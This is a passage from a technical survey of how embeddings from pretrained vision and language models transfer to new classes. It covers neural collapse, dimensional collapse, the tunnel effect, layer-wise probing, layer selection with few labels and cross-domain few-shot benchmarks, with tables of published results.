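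This is limited evidence about frozen embeddings. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran fine-tuned every network and left out linear probes because those did much worse. The more collapsed copies had also trained for longer, so collapse may not be the reason they were harder to retrain. Training with only two source classes is also an extreme setting. With networks pretrained on ImageNet, Kornblith and colleagues found that large differences in class separation barely affected accuracy after fine-tuning.

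In *Principled and Efficient Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) pretrained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100. They measured the spread within the source classes relative to the spread between them, using the trace measure of Papyan and colleagues, and fitted a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 on the frozen embeddings.

| Pretraining on CIFAR-100 | Relative spread of source classes | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
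|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.001 | 54.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.771 | 71.2 |
| Supervised contrastive, linear projection head | 0.792 | 69.9 |
| Supervised contrastive, two-layer projection head | 2.991 | 79.5 |

The last two rows use the same loss and differ only in the projection head, which users discard after pretraining. A nonlinear head made the source classes much looser and raised accuracy by almost ten points. Li and colleagues found that heads of up to three layers also helped when the loss was cross-entropy or squared error. Their explanation is that classes tighten most near the loss, so the tightening mostly affects the head.

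When Li and colleagues varied the strength of data augmentation and of adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network), accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with the spread within the source classes and then fell. Greater spread does not always help because classes can also be spread out in an embedding that does not distinguish them, as in an untrained network.

On the target classes, the relationship reverses. Li and colleagues found that networks with tighter embeddings of the target data had higher transfer accuracy, both among their own networks and among public ImageNet models. In few-shot tests on miniImageNet, a four-layer network had a relative spread of 51.8 on the new classes and a 5-shot accuracy of 69.1%. The figures were 28.2 and 75.9% for a ResNet-12, and 25.6 and 77.2% for a variant of the ResNet-12. This comparison covers only three networks, and their architectures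 differ, but Galanti and colleagues had found the same pattern with CDNV.

The finding on target classes is compatible with the results of Kornblith and colleagues and of Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, who measured collapse on the source classes. Tight, well-separated target classes are nearly equivalent to high accuracy, so they are always desirable. The dispute is therefore about whether tightening the source classes also tightens the target classes.

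Embeddings appear to cluster first by similarities among the images, which new classes share, and later by the pretraining labels, which new classes don't share. In the training runs of Galanti and colleagues, the target classes at first tightened along with the source classes, then loosened slightly. Yang and colleagues saw a similar sequence when they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five labels. The embeddings formed ten clusters early in training, one for each original class, and formed the five label clusters only after training accuracy had reached 100%. When the researchers instead split each class at random into two, giving 20 labels, the embeddings again formed ten clusters first.

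The number of source classes also matters. Following the labels preserves many distinctions when there are a thousand classes, but very few when there are two. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) similarly summarizes the dispute, stating that collapse harms transfer from coarse classes to their subclasses but is compatible with good transfer from a large dataset to small ones. The results of Kornblith and colleagues do not quite fit the second claim, because the more separated embeddings transferred worse from ImageNet to small datasets of cars or flowers. They would fit if the claim covered only fine-tuned networks, or small datasets whose classes resemble the source classes.

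### Setting the degree of collapse

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) tried to produce both loose and tight class clusters in one network. They reasoned that loose clusters help with learning new classes, while tight clusters help with detecting images that belong to no known class, since those images are then less likely to fall inside a known cluster. They discouraged collapse in the network's encoder and encouraged it in the two-layer projector that follows.

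In the encoder they added a penalty that grows when embeddings crowd together. With every embedding z_i in a batch of N scaled to length 1, it is

$$L_{\text{reg}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\ \min_{j\ne i}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert .$$

If any two embeddings coincide, the logarithm goes to minus infinity and the penalty becomes infinite, so full collapse is impossible. They also replaced batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics of the current batch, with group normalization, which computes its statistics from each image separately. They fixed the projector's weights in the evenly spaced arrangement of neural collapse instead of training them.

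The experiments used networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested on eight other datasets. Transfer error is the error of a probe trained on the new classes. False acceptance is the share of unfamiliar images that the network accepts as familiar when the score threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. An uninformative score would give a false acceptance of 95%.

| Network and layer | Relative spread of source classes | Transfer error (%) | False acceptance (%) |
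|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, standard | 0.77 | 49.5 | 94.9 |
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 41.9 | 87.6 |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 66.4 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-18, standard | 1.11 | 49.4 | 97.4 |
| ResNet-18, encoder | 1.76 | 47.7 | 86.2 |
| ResNet-18, projector | 0.34 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| Small vision transformer, standard | 2.47 | 52.7 | 90.2 |
| Small vision transformer, encoder | 5.77 | 52.6 | 90.9 |
| Small vision transformer, projector | 2.75 | 63.5 | 83.2 |

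Within each modified network, the projector detected unfamiliar images better and the encoder transferred better, by 11 to 25 points. The modifications lowered accuracy on the source classes by less than one point. The standard VGG17 and ResNet-18 could not usefully detect unfamiliar images with this score.

The gain over a standard network varies more across architectures. Transfer error fell by 7.7 points for VGG17, 1.7 for ResNet-18 and almost nothing for the vision transformer, even though the transformer's encoder had more than twice the standard network's relative spread. When an ablation on VGG17 replaced group normalization with batch normalization, the encoder's source classes were still more spread out than the standard network's (a relative spread of 1.40 against 0.77), but its transfer error was 52.0%, worse than the standard network's. Most of the improvement on VGG17 therefore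 came from the change of normalization, which may help for reasons other than collapse. Harun and colleagues note that batch statistics work poorly on unfamiliar data.

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, controlled collapse through the loss alone. Their loss is a weighted average of the supervised contrastive loss and the self-supervised one, with weight α on the self-supervised part. They proved that for l equally large classes with many images each, the best embedding avoids full collapse exactly when

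$$\alpha>\frac{l}{\,l-1+\exp\!\big(\tfrac{l}{(l-1)\tau}\big)}.$$

With ten classes, the threshold is 0.80 at a temperature of 0.9 and 0.55 at 0.5. At the common temperature of 0.1, it is about 0.00015, so in practice the limit comes from the finite number of images per class, because α must always exceed 1/m. The spread measured on CIFAR-10 closely followed the theory after the theory was corrected for batch size.

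They then trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes at a temperature of 0.1 and fitted probes on 11 datasets.

| Weight α on the self-supervised loss | Variance within source classes | Mean probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.021 | 68.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.4 |
| 1 | 0.830 | 63.1 |

A moderate spread gave the best result, but only by one point over near-total collapse, while dropping the labels lowered the result by six points. Collapse probably did little harm because Lee and colleagues measured the variance at the output of the projection head but fitted the probes to the encoder beneath it, so the embedding they tested may not have collapsed.

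### Self-supervised objectives that lose dimensions

Self-supervised training has no labels for the embeddings to collapse onto, but the embeddings can still lose whole directions. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) showed that even contrastive losses, which push different images apart, leave the embeddings in a lower-dimensional subspace. The paper attributes this to strong augmentation, which erases features as in the earlier hair-colour example, and to gradient descent on several layers, which tends towards solutions that use few directions.

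Researchers usually count the surviving directions with the effective rank. As *IConE* (2026) defines it, one centres the embeddings, computes the singular values σ_i of the matrix that contains them, and turns these into shares p_i:

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

A matrix with ten equal singular values has an effective rank of 10. If one of the ten is 91 times as large as each of the others, the matrix still has rank 10, but its effective rank is 1.6. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) calls this soft collapse and uses the effective rank to detect it in predictive self-supervised models.

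Researchers are still studying which loss terms prevent collapse. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) tracked effective rank during training, averaged over five runs. When the loss only matched copies of the same image, the rank stayed low. Adding a contrastive term raised the rank but did not stabilise it, while an explicit regulariser kept it steady. The regulariser failed in one combination, with a squared-error matching term, because at the chosen settings its gradient was too weak to offset the pull towards collapse.

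The embedding that people use can have higher rank than the output at the loss. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) shows dimensional collapse after the projection head but not before it. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) explains that a layer's output varies little along a direction if the layer's weights have shrunk there or if they draw on parts of the input that hardly vary. In either case, the layer below can keep its full range of directions. Li and colleagues found the same protection for supervised losses, where the head absorbed the tightening.

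The Cookbook also reports that several studies found an embedding's rank to be a good proxy for its accuracy on later tasks, which would let developers compare networks without labels. *Breaking the Geometric Bottleneck* (2026) found a case where the proxy fails. It trained small networks on CIFAR-10 to imitate CLIP's embeddings, which had an effective rank of 88.7. When trained with cosine similarity alone, the small networks produced embeddings with a rank of about 17, whatever the network's size.

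| Training loss of the small network | Effective rank | Probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to CLIP | 16.8 | 72.2 |
| The same plus a contrastive loss | 40.8 | 54.2 |
| Supervised contrastive loss | 8.0 | 71.7 |

The contrastive loss more than doubled the effective rank but lowered accuracy by 18 points, while the supervised loss halved the rank and barely reduced accuracy. The choice of test partly explains this. The probe had to separate only ten classes, and ten evenly spaced class centres span only nine directions. Extra directions don't help on such a task and can add noise. An embedding with eight effective directions would be much less useful on a task with other classes, but the experiment did not include one.

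## Comparisons of the last layer with earlier layers

In several of the pretraining experiments above, the source classes tightened mostly in the layers nearest the loss, so an earlier layer may give new classes a better embedding than the last one does. To check, researchers freeze the network, fit a linear probe to each layer's output and plot probe accuracy against depth. Alain and Bengio did this for supervised convolutional networks and found that the linear separability of the training classes rose steadily with depth. The curve often looks different for classes outside the training set.

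### What a probe's accuracy measures

No layer can add information about the image, so if linear-probe accuracy rises with depth, the extra layers have made the existing information easier to separate with hyperplanes. If accuracy falls, the layers may have discarded information or put it into a form that needs a curved boundary, and a linear probe cannot distinguish the two. *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) fitted nonlinear probes to a convolutional network and a vision transformer, each divided into five parts, and tested them on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was usually highest with the last one or two parts removed, so a curved boundary did not recover what those parts had lost.

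The size of the probe also affects the curve. The first layer of VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, turns a 32 × 32 image into 64 channels of 32 × 32 values, or 65,536 numbers in total. A ten-class probe on them has about 655,000 weights. Many studies first average each channel over all positions, which leaves 64 numbers. This keeps the probe small but discards information about where things are in the image, which probably lowers accuracy more for early layers than for late ones.

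Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for probes on language models. A probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on may succeed because the embeddings separate these categories, or because the probe has memorised a label for each word. In a control task, every distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever the word appears. The probe's selectivity is

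$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks on part-of-speech labelling, and more selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the embeddings.

Control tasks rely on the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes. Its probe, which prompts the language model, scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. That gap made it the least selective probe in the paper, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A likely reason for the high control score is that the embedding encodes which word is present, so a label that depends only on the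 word can be predicted from it.

Random labels are a less useful control for image probes than for word probes. Words recur between training and test data but photographs do not, so a probe fitted to random image labels scores at chance on new images. Comparing the network with an untrained one is more useful. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, ran both controls on eight language models that received engineering sketches as text. One probe classified the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent, from eight options. Another classified the whole sketch as having too few, enough or too many constraints. The scores are macro-F1, which weights all classes equally.

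| | Relation between two shapes | Status of the whole sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Probe on the pretrained models | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Advantage over the same models with random weights | 0.17 to 0.22 | 0.04 to 0.05 |

The whole-sketch probes scored higher, but pretraining had contributed very little to their success.

A network may also not use the information that a probe can extract from it. When Liang and colleagues asked the models themselves to fill in the relation, the models scored between 0.03 and 0.34. Whether the network uses the information matters much less for transfer than for explaining a model's behaviour with probes, because the new classifier only needs the information to be there.

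### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10. In every network, probe accuracy on the training classes rose through the early layers and then levelled off. They call the layers where it rises the extractor and the rest the tunnel, which begins at the layer whose probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy.

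| First layer at 95% of final accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | 4 | – | – |
| VGG-19 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 20 | 29 | 17 |

On CIFAR-10, the last 12 layers of VGG-19 add no more than a twentieth of its accuracy. The boundary is less sharp in the ResNet. Raising the threshold to 98% moves the ResNet's boundary from layer 20 to layer 29, while VGG-19's stays at layer 7.

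The tunnel layers do change the embeddings. Masarczyk and colleagues estimated the rank at each layer by counting the singular values of the embeddings' covariance matrix that exceed a thousandth of the largest. In the fully connected network and VGG-19, the rank fell in the tunnel to about ten, the number of CIFAR-10 classes. In the ResNet, the rank stayed higher and spiked near layer 29. From layer to layer in the VGG-19 tunnel, the embeddings of each class also moved closer to their centre while the class centres moved apart, much as they do in the last layer during neural collapse.

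The tunnel forms early in training. In VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers collapsed during the first 75 steps, and from early on the tunnel's weights changed much less than the extractor's. Even so, resetting the tunnel's weights to their initial values lowered accuracy significantly.

In networks trained on CIFAR-10, new probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes were usually most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel. Accuracy then fell along with the rank of the representations. A tunnel that keeps about ten directions can separate the ten source classes perfectly while dropping directions that separate other classes.

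Two things lengthened the tunnel:

- **Fewer source classes.** With networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-100 and probed on CIFAR-10, a smaller number of source classes gave a longer tunnel and an earlier drop in accuracy. The shift in the tunnel's start was sometimes small. In a separate set of VGG-19 runs, it began at layer 8 with 30 source classes and at layer 9 with 100.
- **Extra depth.** In fully connected networks of different depths, the tunnel always began at layer 4, so every added layer joined the tunnel.

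The number of training images seemed to matter less, since the VGG-19 tunnel began at layer 7 on both CIFAR-10 and the larger CINIC-10. Wider layers usually lengthened the tunnel, but the effect was not consistent in ResNet-34.

If tunnel layers add so little, a shorter network should do as well on the source classes. Masarczyk and colleagues trained shorter VGGs from scratch and found that accuracy held up until the network was shorter than the original extractor. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) introduces a method that shortens networks automatically by detecting early signs of collapse and removing the trailing layers in the middle of training. The image classifiers it tests keep comparable accuracy.

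### Conditions that weaken the tunnel

All of these experiments used tiny images and at most 100 classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (*What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, 2024) tested how general the effect is with 64 networks and 8,604 probes. They trained 52 of the networks on 100 ImageNet classes and the other 12 on CIFAR, then probed each network on eight other datasets.

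They also changed the definition, because a threshold on source accuracy ignores the new classes. In a 17-layer VGG-style network trained on 32-pixel images, source accuracy reached 95% of its final value at layer 14, but accuracy on the other datasets had been falling since layer 9. Their main measure is instead the share of the best layer's accuracy that the last layer before the classifier retains:

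$$r=100\times\frac{a_{\text{last}}}{a_{\text{best}}}.$$

Here r is the last layer's score as a percentage of the best layer's score. If the best layer scores 50% on a new dataset and the last layer scores 40%, r is 80. Averaged over the eight datasets, r was below 80 in 39 of the 64 networks and at least 95 in only four.

Harun and colleagues then compared networks in matched pairs.

| Change | Average r before | Average r after |
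|---|---|---|
| Random crops and flips during training | 64.3 | 78.4 |
| No pooling in the first two stages (VGG-style, 32-pixel images) | 64.9 | 84.4 |
| 17 layers instead of 11 (VGG-style) | 89.2 | 69.4 |
| ResNet-34 instead of an 11-layer VGG-style network | 87.2 | 62.8 |

The last row was meant to test the effect of the number of weights per training image, but the two networks also differ in depth and design. In a regression on all the variables, the number of weights per image had a small effect, and the choice between convolutional networks and transformers mattered least.

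The number of source classes had the largest effect on r. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, spreading them over 100 classes instead of 10 greatly weakened the tunnel. Raising the number of images per class from 100 to 700 changed little. Luo and colleagues had found the same contrast between classes and images in few-shot error at the last layer. Increasing image size from 32 to 224 pixels had only a small effect on r, less than expected, but a large effect on a measure that combines source and target accuracy. Image size may therefore raise accuracy overall more than it changes which layer is best.

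Harun and colleagues also probed eight public networks pretrained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, some with labels and some without. Most had no tunnel, and two ResNet-50s had a weak one. They therefore revised the hypothesis, proposing that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data and takes up the whole network when the data are diverse enough.

The two groups also disagree about whether the tunnel layers learn anything task-specific. Both trained a network on half of the classes, then on the other half, and tried to recover the first task by retraining.

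| Accuracy on the first task after retraining (%) | From the extractor alone | With the first task's tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 (Masarczyk and colleagues) | 74.4 | 56.1 |
| ResNet-18, 100 ImageNet classes, 224 pixels (Harun and colleagues) | 52.5 | 57.2 |

The last layers, known as the tunnel, hurt performance on CIFAR-10 but helped on the harder task. Someone using an ImageNet-scale network therefore has much less reason to remove them than the CIFAR experiments suggest.

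### Projection heads

Developers of self-supervised methods routinely discard the last layers, called the projection head, after pretraining. Much of the compression near the loss happens in the head, so the encoder beneath it keeps details, such as colour, that a later task may need.

Bordes and colleagues found in 2023 that discarding layers of self-supervised encoders can improve accuracy on later tasks, a result cited in *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025). The same happens in networks trained with labels, as in the collapse-control experiments by Harun, Gallardo and Kanan.

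A projection head is in effect a tunnel of known length, so it is easy to remove. When the head is very small or missing, the encoder's own last layers may act as the tunnel instead, and only probing can show where that tunnel begins.

### Middle layers of language models

A language model such as Llama learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. A linear layer turns each embedding from the model's last layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so the last layer has the same role as in an image classifier with tens of thousands of classes. To get one embedding for a whole text, users often average the last layer's token embeddings.

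Skean and colleagues compared all layers on 32 classification, clustering and ranking tasks from a standard benchmark for text embeddings. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict each token from the ones before it; BERT, which fills in hidden words; and Mamba, which has no attention layers. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, and the average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%. The best layer was often about halfway through the network.

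To explain this, they used an entropy S to measure how widely a layer spreads its embeddings. S is essentially the logarithm of the effective rank defined earlier, so it is low when a few directions hold most of the variation. Computed over the tokens within one text, S dipped sharply in the middle layers of Pythia, stayed high throughout BERT and changed little with depth in Mamba. Pythia's best layers for the benchmark also tended to be near the middle. This need not contradict the tunnel effect, where low rank went with poor transfer, because the rank there measured the spread across different images, and a layer can draw the tokens of one text together while still keeping different texts apart.

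Skean and colleagues then probed five vision transformers on ImageNet. Accuracy rose through to the last layer in four of them, including the supervised ViT and the self-supervised DINOv2. It peaked in the middle only in AIM, which predicts image patches in sequence. They concluded that autoregressive training causes intermediate layers to outperform the last. Autoregressive training cannot be the whole explanation, because they report that intermediate layers also did better in language models that are not autoregressive. ImageNet also favours the last layer, since some of these vision networks were pretrained on it.

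Autoregressive training on sound gives a similar curve. *Listening Forward* (2026) trains audio encoders to predict the embedding of the next patch. In three encoders of increasing size, the best probes were at layers 2, 6 and 11, roughly the middle of each network.

### Large vision encoders

*Perception Encoder* (2025), from Meta, found the same pattern in a network trained to match images with captions. Its largest encoder has 50 layers and 1.9 billion weights and was pretrained on 5.4 billion image–caption pairs. PE-Core-L, which led the earlier few-shot comparison, is a smaller version. The researchers froze the encoder and attached a new module to each layer in turn. They used a small attention block for classification, a language model for questions about images, and detectors or depth estimators for spatial tasks. These modules are much more flexible than linear probes, so the results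 reflect the usable information in each layer more than its linear separability.

Intermediate layers matched or nearly matched AIMv2 on language tasks and DINOv2 on spatial tasks, even though those encoders specialize in these areas. Performance then fell quickly towards the output, though less for tasks closer to the pretraining objective. The last layer did especially badly when the language model had to locate an object described in words.

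The researchers interpret the last layers as a decoder that assembles a single vector to compare with the caption. In a 24-layer version, this decoder took up about six layers. Their changes to the pretraining recipe raised the best layer's object-detection score by almost ten points over ordinary CLIP training, but the last layer's score soon stopped improving, so testing only the output would have missed most of the progress.

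The best layer also depended on the task. The table shows scores for the large encoder with its output taken from three different layers and fed to a frozen language model. The encoder and the small network connecting it to the language model were trained on images and text.

| Layer | Average of four task groups | Documents and charts | Captioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 76.9 | 65.5 | 112.8 |
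| 47 | 78.1 | 65.9 | 115.7 |
| 50 (last) | 75.9 | 56.6 | 116.7 |

The last layer was slightly better on captioning, the task most like the pretraining, but it was more than nine points behind layer 47 on documents and charts.

The researchers then discarded the last three layers, attached a language model to layer 47 and continued training the encoder and the language model together on 70 million examples. The encoder's final layer then performed best in every task group. Performance on locating objects improved greatly even though the new training data contained no object-location examples, so the useful features must already have been in the middle of the network, and the extra training brought them to the output.

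### Probing inside each layer

A transformer layer first exchanges information between tokens (attention), then passes every token through a small feedforward network, which usually widens the vector, applies a nonlinear activation function and projects the result back to the original width. Normalisation comes before both parts, and their outputs are added to a running total called the residual stream. Users normally take the residual stream after the last layer as the embedding. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) instead probed eight points in each layer of 15 vision models and nine language models, with more than 144,000 probes in all.

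The table gives averages over 18 image datasets for models with 307 million weights. These results used the datasets' training sets, so they are not few-shot results.

| Model | Usual output (%) | Activations in the last layer (%) | Best location in hindsight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, supervised | 66.0 | 68.3 | 70.4 |
| DINOv2 | 78.0 | 79.3 | 80.4 |
| AIMv2 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.2 |
| DINOv3 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 81.5 |

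The last column overstates the achievable gain, because Odonnat and colleagues picked the best location by its test accuracy. With 24 layers and eight points in each, they chose among 192 locations, and the best one may score well partly by luck. They also chose the rule of always using the activations after seeing the same results, so that gain may shrink on new datasets too. The activation vector is usually wider than the output, so some of its advantage may come from the larger probe.

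The possible gain grew with the difficulty of the target data (rank correlation 0.87). On Quickdraw, a set of line drawings, the best location beat the usual output by 4.1 to 8.4 points, but on photographs of flowers it gained at most 0.1 points for every model except the supervised ViT. The DINOv2 result on line drawings therefore qualifies the ImageNet curves of Skean and colleagues, in which the same model family did best at the last layer.

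Models that had processed more data in pretraining gained less from using the best location instead of the last layer. Doing so removed 15.7% of the errors of the supervised ViT family and 7.6% of those of DINOv3. This agrees with Harun and colleagues on the value of diverse pretraining, though the model families also differ in many other ways, as Odonnat and colleagues point out.

Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, seem at first to contradict this. Their layer-selection method often picked early or middle layers in CLIP but mostly late ones in networks pretrained only on ImageNet and its variants, and they conclude that layer selection becomes more valuable as pretraining data grow. In their results, however, the average relative gain over the last layer was 6% to 8% for CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, compared with 10%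 to 44% for the three ImageNet networks. Diverse pretraining may spread useful information over more layers and also reduce the gain from selecting a layer other than the last.

Odonnat and colleagues compared embeddings taken from different depths of language models and from different points within a layer. Choosing the best depth improved the score at least as much as choosing the best point in the last layer in all but one model, and choosing both always improved it more. Taking the residual stream from 60% of the way up changed the average score by −1.1 to +1.3 points compared with the usual output. Taking the normalised vector that enters the feedforward network at the same depth raised it by 2.0 to 3.5 points in all nine models.

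### Choosing a layer from few labels

With five classes and five labelled images of each, trying every layer and keeping the best one, as is usually advised, is mostly a choice based on noise. If a user leaves out each of the 25 images in turn and tests on it a probe trained on the others, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about √(0.8 × 0.2/25), or 8 points. The average differences between locations in the table above are between 0.4 and 4.4 points.

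Testing two layers on the same images makes them easier to compare, but small differences in accuracy still take many labels to detect. Suppose layer A is right and layer B wrong on 6% of images, and the reverse happens on 4%. Layer A is then two percentage points more accurate, and it takes about 1,000 labelled images for that gap to reach twice its standard error. With 15% and 5%, the gap is ten points and about 76 images are enough. A few dozen labels can therefore reveal a last layer that is badly suited to the task, but they cannot reliably separate layers of similar accuracy, and each additional candidate layer raises the chance that a worse one scores best by luck.

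Another option is to choose the layer using a different dataset that has plenty of labels. In *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024) fine-tuned six ImageNet networks on 15 classes and measured how well each layer separated five held-out classes. They did this on a dataset of photographs and on one of Chinese calligraphy sorted by artist. The best layer was early in a standard vision transformer, last in the Swin transformer and in between in several others, but for a given network it was usually the same on both datasets. A layer chosen on one dataset is therefore a reasonable starting point for another. However, two datasets are little evidence, and Odonnat and colleagues found that the best depth varied across their 18 datasets. Dyballa and colleagues also used 100 labelled examples per class for their probes, more than a few-shot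 task provides.

A user can also avoid the choice by combining several layers. The method of Batra and colleagues fits a ridge regression to each layer and starts with the layer that scores best. For each remaining layer ℓ it removes whatever the chosen layers already contain, fits the rest to the error that remains, and picks the layer with the lowest

$$\text{Score}(\ell)=\text{Loss}_\ell+\alpha\,(1-\text{Iso}_\ell)+\gamma\,\text{Red}_\ell-\eta\,\text{Tri}_\ell .$$

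Iso is high when a layer's variance is spread evenly over directions, Red measures overlap with the layers already chosen, and Tri grows as the class centres move apart. After choosing three or four layers, the method joins their embeddings into one vector and trains a probe on it.

With frozen DINOv2-S and 200 bird species, this gave 83.1%, compared with 76.3% for the last layer and 77.9% for the last three layers joined. On miniImageNet, where the last layer scored 93.7%, it added only half a point. Some of the larger gains may come from undertrained probes. CLIP's last layer scored 19.7% on the bird species after 15 passes over the data, which suggests that the probe had not converged.

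The selection rule itself may matter less than using layers from different depths. The table shows two text-classification tasks with the language model ModernBERT.

| Accuracy (%) | Scenario of a request | Topic of a request |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 62.8 | 78.1 |
| Last four layers | 63.4 | 79.2 |
| Four random layers | 77.5 | 93.9 |
| Four selected layers | 78.5 | 94.5 |

Picking four layers at random requires no labels and captured nearly all of the gain. But Batra and colleagues trained these probes on full training sets and used a fifth of the training labels to select layers. Joining four layers also makes the embedding four times as long. With five examples per class, the extra directions can add noise to the estimated class centres, as in the earlier worked example, so the gain might not carry over to few-shot transfer.

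Choosing the layer in advance is therefore safer when there are only a few labels. For photographs of ordinary objects and a network with large, diverse pretraining, the last layer of the encoder, below any projection head, is a sensible default. A layer some way before the output is probably better for unusual images or a network pretrained on few classes. For text embeddings from a language model, the middle layers are a reasonable first choice. Sometimes no layer is good enough. For kidney abnormalities in CT scans, *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) reports an AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) of 0.605 for a probe on the best layer of a pretrained encoder and 0.840 after fine-tuning the whole encoder.

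## Tests on data unlike the pretraining data

On the kidney scans, a probe on the best frozen layer did little better than guessing, while fine-tuning worked well. A probe can fail on unfamiliar data for two reasons. The embedding may lack the information that distinguishes the new classes, in which case more labels cannot help much. Or the embedding may contain that information, but the classes also differ in some irrelevant way in the few labelled examples, and the probe relies on that difference instead.

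Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates. One depends on a bird's shape and averages +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The other depends on the background and averages +2 for water and −2 for land. Both have a standard deviation of 0.5. If every labelled waterbird is on water and every labelled landbird is on land, the class centres differ by 2 along the shape coordinate and by 4 along the background coordinate. The nearest-centre rule therefore gives the background twice the weight of the shape. The table shows the rule's errors when the centres are known exactly and each coordinate is normally distributed around its average.

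| Labelled examples | Error on birds in their usual surroundings | Error on birds in the other surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Background always matches the bird | 0.0004% | 99.6% |
| Each kind of bird equally often on land and water | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The embedding is the same in both rows, and only the choice of labelled examples differs. The faulty classifier even looks better on familiar photographs. To find out which kind of failure occurred, a researcher can fit a probe to many balanced examples of the new data. If that probe works, the embedding already contained the information.

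### Crops, satellite images, skin lesions and X-rays

Guo, Codella and colleagues (2019), in *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, assembled four datasets that are progressively less like ordinary photographs. The first contains photographs of diseased crops, a specialised subject. Satellite images lack perspective, images of skin lesions also lack everyday scenes, and chest X-rays lack colour as well. They pretrained a small ResNet-10 network on the miniImageNet source classes and ran 600 five-way tasks for each setting, where guessing gives 20% accuracy.

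| 5-way accuracy (%) at 5 / 20 / 50 shots | Random weights, frozen | Pretrained, frozen | Pretrained, all layers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop diseases | 69.7 / 83.4 / 86.6 | 87.5 / 94.5 / 96.6 | 89.3 / 95.5 / 97.7 |
| Satellite images | 58.0 / 68.9 / 71.7 | 75.7 / 84.1 / 86.6 | 79.1 / 87.6 / 90.9 |
| Skin lesions | 37.9 / 47.2 / 50.9 | 43.6 / 52.8 / 57.3 | 48.1 / 59.3 / 66.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 21.8 / 25.7 / 26.2 | 25.4 / 30.8 / 36.0 | 26.0 / 31.3 / 35.5 |

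At five shots, pretraining on photographs raised the frozen network's accuracy by about 18 points on crops and satellite images, but by only 6 on skin lesions and 4 on X-rays. The skin results suggest that the embedding lacked useful information, because the advantage of fine-tuning grew from 4.5 points at five shots to 9.1 at 50. That advantage should have shrunk if the frozen probe had only needed more labels to find the right direction. The X-ray results are harder to interpret. Accuracy rose with more labels, but fine-tuning did no better than the frozen network, so the task may be too hard to learn from 50 images per class.

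Fine-tuning only the last pretrained layer worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole network. Averaged over all datasets and shots, the two approaches scored 67.4% and 67.2%, while the frozen network scored 64.2%. Methods built for few-shot learning did worse than all three. Prototypical Networks averaged 59.8%, and Matching Networks averaged 50.2%, which was worse than random weights (54.0%).

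A follow-up, *Self-training for Few-shot Transfer Across Extreme Task Differences* (2020), treated plain pretraining with a linear classifier as the strongest existing method on this benchmark. Researchers still use the four datasets, for example in *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026).

### Frozen encoders in specialist fields

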